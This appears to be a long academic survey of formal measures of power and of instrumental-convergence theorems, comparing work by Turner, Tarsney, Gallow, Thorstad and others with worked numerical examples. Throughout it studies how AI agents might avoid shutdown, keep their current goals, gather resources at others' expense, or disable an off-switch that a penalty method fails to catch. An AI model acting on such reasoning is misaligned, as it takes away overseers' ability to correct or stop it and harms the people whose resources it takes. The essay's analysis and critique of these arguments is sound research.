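
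| Agent's situation | Empowerment | Information carried by actions | Goal revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever for its goal | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | Always |
| Always pulls the same lever | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | One time in three |
| Pulls a lever at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | One time in three |
| Pulls the lever for its goal, but someone has secretly rewired the levers | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | Never |

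In the last case, the lever for X leads to Y, the lever for Y leads to Z and the lever for Z leads to X. Like the swapped labels in the previous section, this rewiring leaves empowerment unchanged, because an observer who knows the wiring can still work out the agent's goal from the ending. But the agent's capability for every goal is now 0, so the sum in the formula for individual power is also 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

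Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring of this kind never changes goal revelation if all goals are equally likely. In their example with two goals, a working interface delivers the right outcome 90 per cent of the time, which gives 0.9 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.531 bits. If someone swaps the two outcomes, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants and the floor drops to 0.

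They also give a numerical example of the gap between empowerment and the ability to attain goals. A person has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. One version of an assistant blocks her way to the rooms but lets her flip any of seven switches unrelated to her goals. She has eight options at each step (flip one switch or wait), which gives her 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another version freezes the switches and opens the rooms. She can then enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter, which gives 13 possible outcomes and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Her empowerment is 5.3 bits higher with the first version, even though she can't attain any of her goals.

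Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how often the quantities disagree outside such contrived cases. In every state, an agent chose once among eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The goals were the five outcomes, and the agent always took the best action for its goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits, calculated with ζ = 1.

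The state with the most empowerment in an environment also had the most goal revelation 57.8 per cent of the time. The state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor 41.8 per cent of the time. The disagreements were usually small, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement fell as the researchers added more actions and outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the test conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had rewired anything.

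They also derive a second lower bound on goal revelation, which works for overlapping goals and which a company could estimate from a system's usage records. It requires only the share of attempts that attain the intended goal and the average number of goals each attempt satisfies, intended or not. For levers that jam 20 per cent of the time, both numbers are 0.8 and the bound is 0.89 bits. The bound has to be read alongside the success rate, because failing every time also reveals something about the goal. With the rewired levers, every attempt fails, but the bound is still 0.585 bits.

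### Competence and knowledge

POWER assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy for each reward function. Like a reachable set, it therefore counts things the agent doesn't know how to do, such as choosing a winning lottery ticket (Turner and colleagues' example). They also define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function.

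They illustrate it with an agent that can go left, where it can easily reach two endings, or right, where there are three. On the right, an enormous number of actions lead to one ending, and only one action leads to each of the other two. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach both endings on the left and the easy one on the right, and to 5/6 if it also finds the two actions that lead to the remaining endings. Before it finds those two actions, the agent has more power on the left, where it can choose between two endings, than on the right, where it knows how to reach only one. Afterwards it has more power on the right, where it can choose among three.

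Individual power takes competence into account, because Heitzig and Potham calculate capabilities from a model of how a person would actually behave. Adding options can therefore reduce a person's power if she makes mistakes. Suppose she is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. Her empowerment would rise with every added option. With ζ = 2, her power would rise from 1.06 bits with three options to 1.47 bits with nine, then fall to 0.98 bits with thirty. With a hundred options it would be −0.25 bits, because she would pick the right one only about 9 per cent of the time.

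The table compares the measures in the key example. The "as it acts" column uses the second version of POWER, and individual power uses ζ = 2 and ignores delay.

| Situation | POWER, best policy | POWER, as it acts | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After going off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| In the room, levers always work | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 20 per cent of pulls jam the levers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.268 |
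| 20 per cent of pulls lead to a wrong ending | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.94 | 0.663 |
| Levers pick an ending at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.585 | 0 |
| Levers work but have no labels | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.585 | 1.585 |
| Someone has secretly rewired the levers | 0.75 | 0.375 | Minus infinity | 1.585 |

When the levers are rewired, the agent aims for the ending with the highest reward but always gets one of the other two, so on average it does worse than if it had gone off. Only the two measures that depend on the agent's actual behaviour show this.

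That advantage depends on an accurate model of behaviour. The model has to predict how a person would pursue goals she may never have had, and observation alone may not be enough to determine this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their floor holds for the modelled person, and for the real one only to the extent that the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system could adopt a convenient but inaccurate model and so overestimate people's power.

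### The list of goals

Both measures can handle the example in which X, Y and Z are shades of grey paint and O is a cure for a disease, but only if someone specifies that the shades hardly matter. For POWER, the rewards for the shades could range from 0 to 0.1 while the reward for the cure ranges from 0 to 1. POWER is then 0.075 in the room and 0.5 after going off. For individual power, the list could contain "any shade of grey" as a single goal. The agent then has 0 bits in either place, so the key no longer gives it an advantage. Individual power still can't show that the cure matters more, because neutrality gives every goal on the list the same weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the weights could instead be based on evidence about people's actual goals.

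The results can therefore depend heavily on the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible reward function gives 1 to a dead end and 0 to everything else, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Less extreme choices also affect the results. If each reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, POWER is 0.271 in the room and 0.1 after going off, so the key almost triples it. If the probability is 0.9, the figures are 0.999 and 0.9, so the key raises POWER by only about 11%.

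Broad goals also reduce the value of the key. Suppose the list contains every possible set of endings, such as "X or O", which makes 15 goals. After going off, the agent has attained the 8 goals that include O, which is 3 bits. In the room, it can attain any goal except O alone, which is 14 goals or 3.81 bits. The key now adds 0.81 bits instead of 1.585.

POWER also depends on the units used for rewards. If the rewards for O ranged from 0 to 1,000 while the others stayed between 0 and 1, POWER would be 500 after going off and 0.75 in the room. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem because a capability is always between 0 and 1, so no single goal can dominate the total.

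Heitzig and Potham recognise that people could distort or manipulate the list of goals, for example by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to include. In the key example, this adds the room to the list and gives the agent there 2 bits. But the result then depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, as a count of reachable states does.

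### Penalising an agent's own gains

Designers can also use such a measure to discourage an agent from gaining power. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. For each of several auxiliary goals, they compare how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after doing nothing. They add up the absolute differences, divide by the total it could achieve after doing nothing, and multiply by a weight that the designer chooses. Gains count as well as losses, because otherwise an agent about to be switched off could avoid shutdown without penalty. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner,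 Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) needed only one auxiliary goal in much larger worlds. The simplest version of the method failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because shutdown came a step too late for the comparison to include most of the gain. The method measures the agent's abilities and not those of the people around it, partly because it is hard to specify what actions a human has available, as Turner explained on the podcast AXRP. He also doubted that the method would restrain very capable systems in practice, since competing companies would be tempted to keep lowering the penalty.

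## Why most goals favour keeping more options

An agent has more POWER after taking the key than after going off, but an agent that wants only O has no use for the extra POWER. So how much POWER an action brings isn't enough to predict whether an agent will choose it. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we can still ask how many possible goals would make the action the best choice. Turner and colleagues proved the best-known results on this question. Tarsney has since proved related results with weaker assumptions about goals, and other philosophers dispute what these results imply about AI.

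### Counting permutations of a reward

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and compare two actions across all the resulting permutations. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many permutations favour it as favour the other, whatever reward function we start from.

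For now, suppose the agent in the key example cares only about its long-run average reward, so delay doesn't matter. One ending has a reward of 1, and every other state has 0. The agent does better with the key if the reward is on X, Y or Z, and by going off if it is on O, so the key is better in three of the four permutations. A full shuffle can also put the reward on the start or the room, but the agent only passes through those states, so both actions are equally good in those two cases.

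The size of the majority depends on the rewards. If the four endings all have different rewards, there are 24 ways to arrange them. O has the highest reward in 6 of these, and the key is better in the other 18. If three endings are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, there are four arrangements. The key is better in the one where O is worth 0. In the other three it makes no difference, because the agent can get 1 with or without it.

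### When one set of options contains a copy of another

Turner and colleagues give a test that doesn't require checking every permutation. It uses visit distributions, which record how much discounted time an agent spends in each state. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every distribution in the second set into a distribution in the first.

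To see how this works, add a hall to the key example, so that an agent that goes off spends one step in the hall before it reaches O. With γ = 0.9, two of the visit distributions are:

| Policy | Start | Hall | Room | O | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go off through the hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Key, then lever for X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

If we swap the hall with the room, and O with X, the first row becomes the second. The policies that take the key therefore include a copy of the policy that goes off, plus the policies for Y and Z.

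According to the first theorem, if the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most rewards, at any discount rate. POWER is an average over a distribution of reward functions, so "most" means most permutations of that distribution. The copy only has to include visit distributions that are uniquely best for some reward function, since an optimal agent never needs the others. In the example, the room has at least as much POWER as the hall under most rewards.

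By the second theorem, if the policies that begin with one action contain a copy of the policies that begin with another, the first action tends to be optimal over the second. The theorem requires that the agent can reach the states that follow these two actions only by taking one of them now. Otherwise, swapping the rewards could also change the value of some third action. The first action also tends to seek more POWER, provided that the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the second.

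The proof pairs each reward function that favours going off with the one obtained by swapping the rewards of the hall and the room, and those of O and X. This exchanges the values of going off and the plan "key, then X". Going off was better than every plan that takes the key, including this one, so after the swap taking the key is better. Different reward functions have different partners, because repeating the swap restores the original. Going off is therefore better in at most half of the permutations that favour one action over the other. Some reward functions that favour the key, such as those that put the highest reward on Y, have partners that also favour it, so the key can be better in more than half.

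Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to a robot moving through a room with a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some of the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

### Delay, shutdown and detours

The original key example has no hall, so the agent can reach O one step sooner than the other endings. Neither theorem applies, because no swap turns a row with 9 visits to O into a row with 0.9 visits to the room and 8.1 to X. Delay can also reverse which choice most agents prefer. Suppose each agent gets a reward of 1 in three of the four endings and nothing elsewhere. There are four possible agents of this kind, and three of them get the reward in O. With γ = 0.9, each of those three gets 9 by going off and only 8.1 by taking the key, so three of the four agents go off.

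For this reason, Turner and colleagues prove a further theorem about agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It compares the share of time that an agent spends in each state in the long run, and leaves out what happens on the way. In the key example, each plan takes the agent to one final state, where it stays. The set of X, Y and Z contains a copy of the set containing only O, so agents tend to end up in X, Y or Z.

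If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, we can work out how much delay matters. Taking the key is better when

(1 − γ)R(room) + γ × (highest of R(X), R(Y) and R(Z)) > R(O)

R(O) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below the left-hand side equals the average of the left-hand side. That average is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The key is therefore optimal with probability 0.625 if γ = 0.5 and 0.725 if γ = 0.9, and the probability approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. This limit doesn't depend on the range of rewards, because each of the four endings is equally likely to be the best.

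Turner and colleagues are mainly interested in shutdown, which designers often model as a state the agent can never leave, like O. If the agent could otherwise end up in any of several states, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, immediate death leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's normal score.

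An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The first move lets the agent reach three endings and the second only two of those three, but the first is a detour for most reward functions.

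### Dreamland

A count of permutations depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and Thorstad uses this to challenge the shutdown argument. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going there.

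The same thing happens in the key example if five harmless permanent states replace O. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, each of the eight endings is equally likely to be the best. Going off is then optimal with probability 5/8, and taking the key with probability 3/8.

Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers can remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland to go to. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between dream states, they give up the kind of argument, based on counting states, that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

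The second reply is more plausible, and it doesn't make the theorems useless. If an agent always values the five dream states equally, they amount to one ending and the key is again optimal with probability 3/4. But if the agent also values X, Y and Z equally, the probability falls to 1/2. The theorems are still true, but anyone who applies them has to show that the extra endings differ in ways an agent might care about. That is easy to believe when the choice is between being switched off and being able to act in the world, but the evidence has to come from outside the mathematics.

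### Random agents without discounted rewards

The agents in Tarsney's decision trees care only about final outcomes, of which there are at least three, so he does not use discounted rewards. Each branch offers a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over these outcomes. An agent that can choose between X and Y can also toss a coin to decide, which gives it a lottery with equal chances of each. The agent takes the branch that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility.

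To represent ignorance about goals, Tarsney defines a random agent. Its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely they are.
- No range of possible utilities has zero probability.
- The agent is certain to prefer some outcome to another.

The utilities don't have to be independent. If two branches are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

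Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking branches is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two branches, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. His first four propositions apply these definitions to four ways of ranking branches by power:

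| Relation | Branch A gives more power than branch B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in B is inside A's set and not on its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we swap some outcomes in B | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we swap some outcomes in B | Strict |

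For an example of inclusion, suppose the room has a fourth lever, for O. The agent then loses nothing by taking the key. If no two endings are equally good, the best one is X, Y or Z with probability 3/4, and the agent takes the key. With probability 1/4 the best ending is O, which the agent can get either way, so it takes the key half the time. The total is

3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 7/8

Tarsney's general proof uses the same reasoning. Extra lotteries can't make a branch worse, and for any extra lottery, some range of utility functions ranks it above everything in the smaller set. A random agent has a positive probability of having a utility function in that range.

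Inclusion also handles Dreamland better than permutation counts do. Suppose five dream states replace O, but the room also has a lever for each of them. A random agent then takes the key with probability 3/8 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 11/16. Adding more dream states moves this probability closer to 1/2 but never below it. A majority of random agents will therefore choose Dreamland only if it offers something they can't have elsewhere, and an agent that is free to act could presumably dream too.

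Interiority requires that the agent can improve on a lottery in every direction. Suppose going off leads to one of the four endings at random, and the room has a reliable lever for each. Any agent that prefers one ending to another can do better with a lever than a random draw, so it is certain to take the key. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might have a similar effect, because they can help with almost any goal.

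### Powers over different outcomes

Most choices give up some outcomes to gain others, and Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever apply exactly. His other two relations therefore do not depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. In the original key example, swapping O with X turns the only lottery available after going off into one of the lotteries available in the room, so the key gives more power by permuted inclusion.

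The key is better for most random agents in that example if no endings tie, but permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee a majority in general. Suppose one branch leads to X with probability 1/2, Y with probability 1/3 and Z with probability 1/6. The other branch offers a choice between two lotteries:

| Lottery | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one on the first branch | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| One choice on the second branch | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
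| Another choice on the second branch | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The second branch contains a copy of the first, with X and Y swapped, and has a lottery left over. Z is equally likely in every case, so only the agent's preference between X and Y matters. It takes the first branch if it prefers X and the second if it prefers Y. A random agent is equally likely to take either branch, because the extra lottery only helps agents that would have taken the second branch anyway.

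Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Suppose going off leads to O with probability 0.7 and to each of the other endings with probability 0.1. The room has reliable levers for X, Y and Z, and a fourth lever that leads to O half the time and otherwise to X, Y or Z at random. By choosing among the levers with suitable probabilities, the agent can get X with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. It can also shift these probabilities slightly in any direction. Agents that want only X, only Y or only Z take the key. An agent that wants only O goes off, because that leads to O with probability 0.7, while the best lever leads to O with probability 0.5. The convergence is therefore strict but not absolute.

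To prove the general result, Tarsney considers agents that are indifferent between branch B and its copy inside branch A. These agents strictly prefer A, because they can improve slightly on anything in the copy. Some agents that slightly prefer B to the copy therefore still prefer A. Since a random agent is equally likely to prefer B or the copy, these extra agents make it more likely to prefer A than B.

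### Why no ranking is complete

Tarsney's fifth proposition limits this approach, because it implies that no ranking that compares every pair of branches can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With four endings, his proof compares two rooms. In the first, the agent can rule out any one ending, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one ending to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

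An agent that is easy to please finds three endings perfect and one worthless. It gets an expected utility of 1 in the first room, where it can rule out the bad ending, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please finds one ending perfect and the others worthless, so it gets 1/3 in the first room and 1/2 in the second. Most random agents choose the first room if nearly all of them are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both possibilities meet Tarsney's conditions, so not knowing an agent's goals doesn't settle which room gives more power.

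The measures from earlier sections also disagree about these rooms:

| Measure | Room where the agent rules out an ending | Room where the agent favours an ending |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.415 bits | 0.208 bits |
| Individual power, with the four endings as goals and ζ = 2 | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, with independent rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each measure ranks any two situations, so by Tarsney's result none of them can always predict what a random agent will do. To predict which room an agent would choose, we would need to know something about how agents of that kind get their goals. Tarsney thinks convergence will be more informative about agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power, which appeals to agents whether they are easy or hard to please.

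### Whether the thesis is true by definition

In Tarsney's framework, more power means more or better lotteries to choose from, so random agents unsurprisingly tend to choose it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) raises a related objection to defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost. Such power is valuable by definition, but that doesn't show that superintelligent AI would seek it, since free birthday candles are also valuable by definition and nobody expects superintelligent AI to hoard them.

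Gallow is less sure that power is valuable if it means having more options, because more options take longer to consider and an agent with more options than its neighbours may provoke resentment. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, for example whether it means making the goal more probable.

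Turner and colleagues' detour example shows that it isn't true by definition that seeking POWER is optimal. Tarsney concedes that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he gives two reasons to take them seriously. The results imply that some agents would give something up or take a risk to gain power, and they apply to things that nobody defines as power.

Survival usually gives an agent more lotteries to choose from. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one lottery remains. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, along with others. Free information also never removes a lottery and may add some, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done.

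These replies show that the thesis can be informative, but mostly through the examples, since simple mathematics is enough to show that an agent is never worse off when it gains options without giving anything up.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the thesis with his own model of random desires. An imaginary superintelligence called Sia assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent, and each comes from a distribution symmetric around the same average. Gallow lets Sia care about its own choices as well as their results. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike taking a break to seize resources.

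In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of them, whatever they lead to. With three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best, and with four, at least 12.5 per cent. On these assumptions, nobody can be confident that Sia will do any particular thing, or that it won't.

Gallow finds three biases. One is that, if the values of results follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over its possible results, and averages are usually less extreme than single values. An act with only one possible result is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

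Sia also tends to keep its current desires. Suppose it can either change its desires and then choose A, or keep them and choose between A and B later. There are three possible results: A with new desires, A with the old desires, and B with the old desires. If each is equally likely to be the one Sia likes best, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when Sia takes a prize. If there are 100 prizes and each is equally likely to be the best, Sia waits on the first day with probability 99/100. In the key example, three of the four plans begin with taking the key, so Sia takes it with probability 3/4, as in Turner and colleagues' model.

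Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, since Sia can't be sure what it would choose afterwards. He also argues that a bias towards having more choices can make Sia risk its life. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if it survives. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

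This example depends on treating survival after one round of roulette and survival after two rounds as different outcomes that Sia might want. If Sia only cares whether it survives, playing only adds danger. Gallow's model has a similar weakness to Turner and colleagues' model, because its predictions depend on which differences between outcomes an agent could care about.

A random agent can be more likely than not to gather resources even if, as in Gallow's result, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. Suppose each act is a complete plan, and 99 out of 100 plans begin with buying a computer. The best plan then probably begins with buying a computer, even though no plan is favoured over any other. The bias Gallow finds towards acts that leave more choices for later works the same way, so the disagreement is about whether resources and survival open up more plans than they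 close off. He doubts that eliminating humanity would open up more than it closes off, because other agents tend to create more decisions, and a world without them might offer fewer.

In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that critics should challenge his probability distribution over desires, and he asked which one they would use instead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the question by arguing, without a distribution over goals, that the possibility of being overridden by humans is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. The paper concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question. Even the claim that there is always some disadvantage needs an assumption about goals, since an agent that wanted to be switched off would welcome an override.

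### From possible goals to actual agents

All of these models assume ignorance about an agent's goals, but designers choose what to train an AI system to do. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more permutations that favour crime, but it would hardly change the chance that he commits a crime.

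Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that a theorem that ignores designers shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "most" weights every permutation equally, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think reward functions that create no bad incentives may be hard to find.

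The example with the key shows how much difference training could make. Suppose designers want an agent to switch off, and training makes it want only O in 90 per cent of cases. In the other cases, each ending is equally likely to be its favourite. In the limit as γ approaches 1, this training lowers the probability that the agent takes the key from 75 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Designers might still find 7.5 per cent unacceptable if taking the key could be disastrous. Similarly, Tarsney thinks a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

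Training does sometimes produce unintended goals. Thorstad describes a game-playing agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand human values well enough to avoid mistakes of this kind. His evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when carrying out a task.

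Thorstad's other main objection is that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Turner et al. and Tarsney avoid this problem within their own models by asking which action is best given everything the agent values. An agent that hates robbery, for example, would assign low utility to every outcome that involves robbing a bank. Tarsney's agents don't care how they reach an outcome, but he suggests that letting them care would mainly rule out absolute convergence. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to have a basic aversion to power than a basic attraction to it.

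The objection is stronger against the claim that agents that keep their options open will disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't prove this. An agent might resist being switched off without wanting to control anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that convergence may not lead AI systems to destroy humanity. They compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without wiping out all their rivals, perhaps because states place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

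Turner and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, partly because agents rarely learn optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies.

A narrower claim than Bostrom's withstands all these objections. If we know nothing about an agent's goals and one choice adds options without removing any, the agent is more likely than not to make that choice. If each choice removes some options, it is reasonable to guess that the agent will make the one that leaves more, but only when the options differ in ways the agent might care about and it loses little by waiting. Knowledge of how designers trained the agent can override either prediction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests a language model for this kind of behaviour, concludes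 that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what evidence is needed to support it.

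## Which kinds of control are worth their cost

Almost any agent would accept more control if it had to give up nothing to get it. In practice, gaining control takes time or resources, carries risk, or rules out other options, so an agent will pass up some kinds of control that would be useful to have. Gallow writes that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he probably wouldn't try to get it, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. He makes the same point about an AI system whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, since gathering resources first would delay the milk.

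Some people have replied to Gallow that power would cost a superintelligent agent less. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right that desires determine how much a cost matters. But a more capable agent can get the same resources with fewer hours of work and less chance of failure, whatever it wants.

### Survival

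Tarsney argues that survival adds options because a surviving agent could still do nothing. This requires "a modicum of idealization", since it assumes that an idle agent has the same effects as an absent one. But a man who wants his family to receive his life insurance can't bring that about by staying alive and doing nothing. An idle AI system still uses electricity, and its presence may change how people act.

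Survival can also be worthless to an agent that has nothing left to do. Suppose a robot only wants a door to stay shut, and it has just welded the door. If nothing it could do later would make the door more secure, it has no reason to spend resources on its own survival. But it does have a reason to survive if the weld might fail in ten years and need repair.

### Information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the utility an agent can expect. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If e is what the agent might learn and a is an action, then

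Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

where EU is expected utility. On the left, the agent learns e and then picks the best action for it. On the right, it has to pick one action for every possible e. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could pick the same action each time. It is larger if there is a chance that the information will lead the agent to a better choice.

In the version of the key example where the levers have no labels, an agent values Y at 1, O at 0.6 and the other endings at 0. Taking the key would get it Y only one time in three, so it chooses O and gets 0.6. If it can first find out whether the left-hand lever leads to Y, it does better on average. One time in three the lever does lead to Y, and the agent takes the key and gets 1. Otherwise it would have to guess between the other two levers, which is worth only 0.5, so it chooses O. Its average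 is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.6, or about 0.73. The information is therefore worth about 0.13, and the agent would give up no more than that to get it.

Good's theorem assumes that looking has no cost and doesn't affect anything the outcome depends on. If a guard changes the lock whenever someone inspects the levers, inspecting them has a cost. Wheeler holds that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of this kind, but Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false.

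Gallow gives an example of an agent that gives up paperclips to stay ignorant. The agent wants only paperclips, and it will soon decide whether to give one away. Yesterday, a predictor who is never wrong analysed the agent's program, and gave the agent 100 paperclips if it was going to give one away. The predictor will reveal the prediction before the agent decides, unless the agent gives up 90 paperclips to keep it hidden.

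Suppose the agent always makes the choice it would be most glad to learn it had made. If it doesn't know the prediction, it gives the paperclip away, because doing so is a sign that it already has the 100. If it does know, giving one away only loses it a paperclip, so it keeps the paperclip, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. It expects 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips if it spends 90 to avoid learning the prediction, and none if it doesn't. An agent that could stick to a plan would end up with 99, because it wouldn't spend the 90 and would give one paperclip away even after learning the prediction.

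Wheeler might count the change in the agent's later behaviour as a hidden cost. Either way, the exception arises only if someone can predict what the agent will do with the information. Such prediction is unusual when the agent is a person, but easier to imagine when it is a program, which others can copy and test.

### All-purpose resources

Tarsney thinks the argument is weaker for resources than for survival and information, because it depends on money, energy or computing power being useful for any goal. Even money gives an agent control only while other people are willing to sell things.

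*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models how an agent would treat resources. The model divides the world into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region and decides which of its resources to commit there. An action can use resources up, return them or produce more. Technology counts as a resource because it makes new actions possible. The agent follows the plan that maximizes its utility, which is the sum of separate utilities for the final state of each region.

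A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it borrows and at some point produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

- Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region, and a cheap lunch there needs no resources that its best plan uses elsewhere. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
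- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

The proofs are short. They compare any plan that gets nothing from the region with one that collects the cheap lunch and uses the gain elsewhere. The second plan does better elsewhere and loses nothing the agent cares about in the region, so the first plan can't be optimal.

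### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may weight some regions more than others.

Suppose people live in a region that reads 1011, and a second region reads 0000. The agent gives each 1 in the second region a weight of 1. If it left the people's region alone, it would have to burn two of the four 0s in the second region to turn the other two into 1s. The table shows what it does instead:

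| Weight on the people's region | What 1011 turns into | 1s in the second region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four Xs | 4 |
| 0.4 | Four Xs | 4 |
| 0.6 | Two 1s and two Xs | 3 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1 |

The agent changes the row at every one of these weights. With a low weight it uses the region as fuel, and with a high weight it rewrites the region to suit its own values. If the people wanted 1011, they lose out in both cases.

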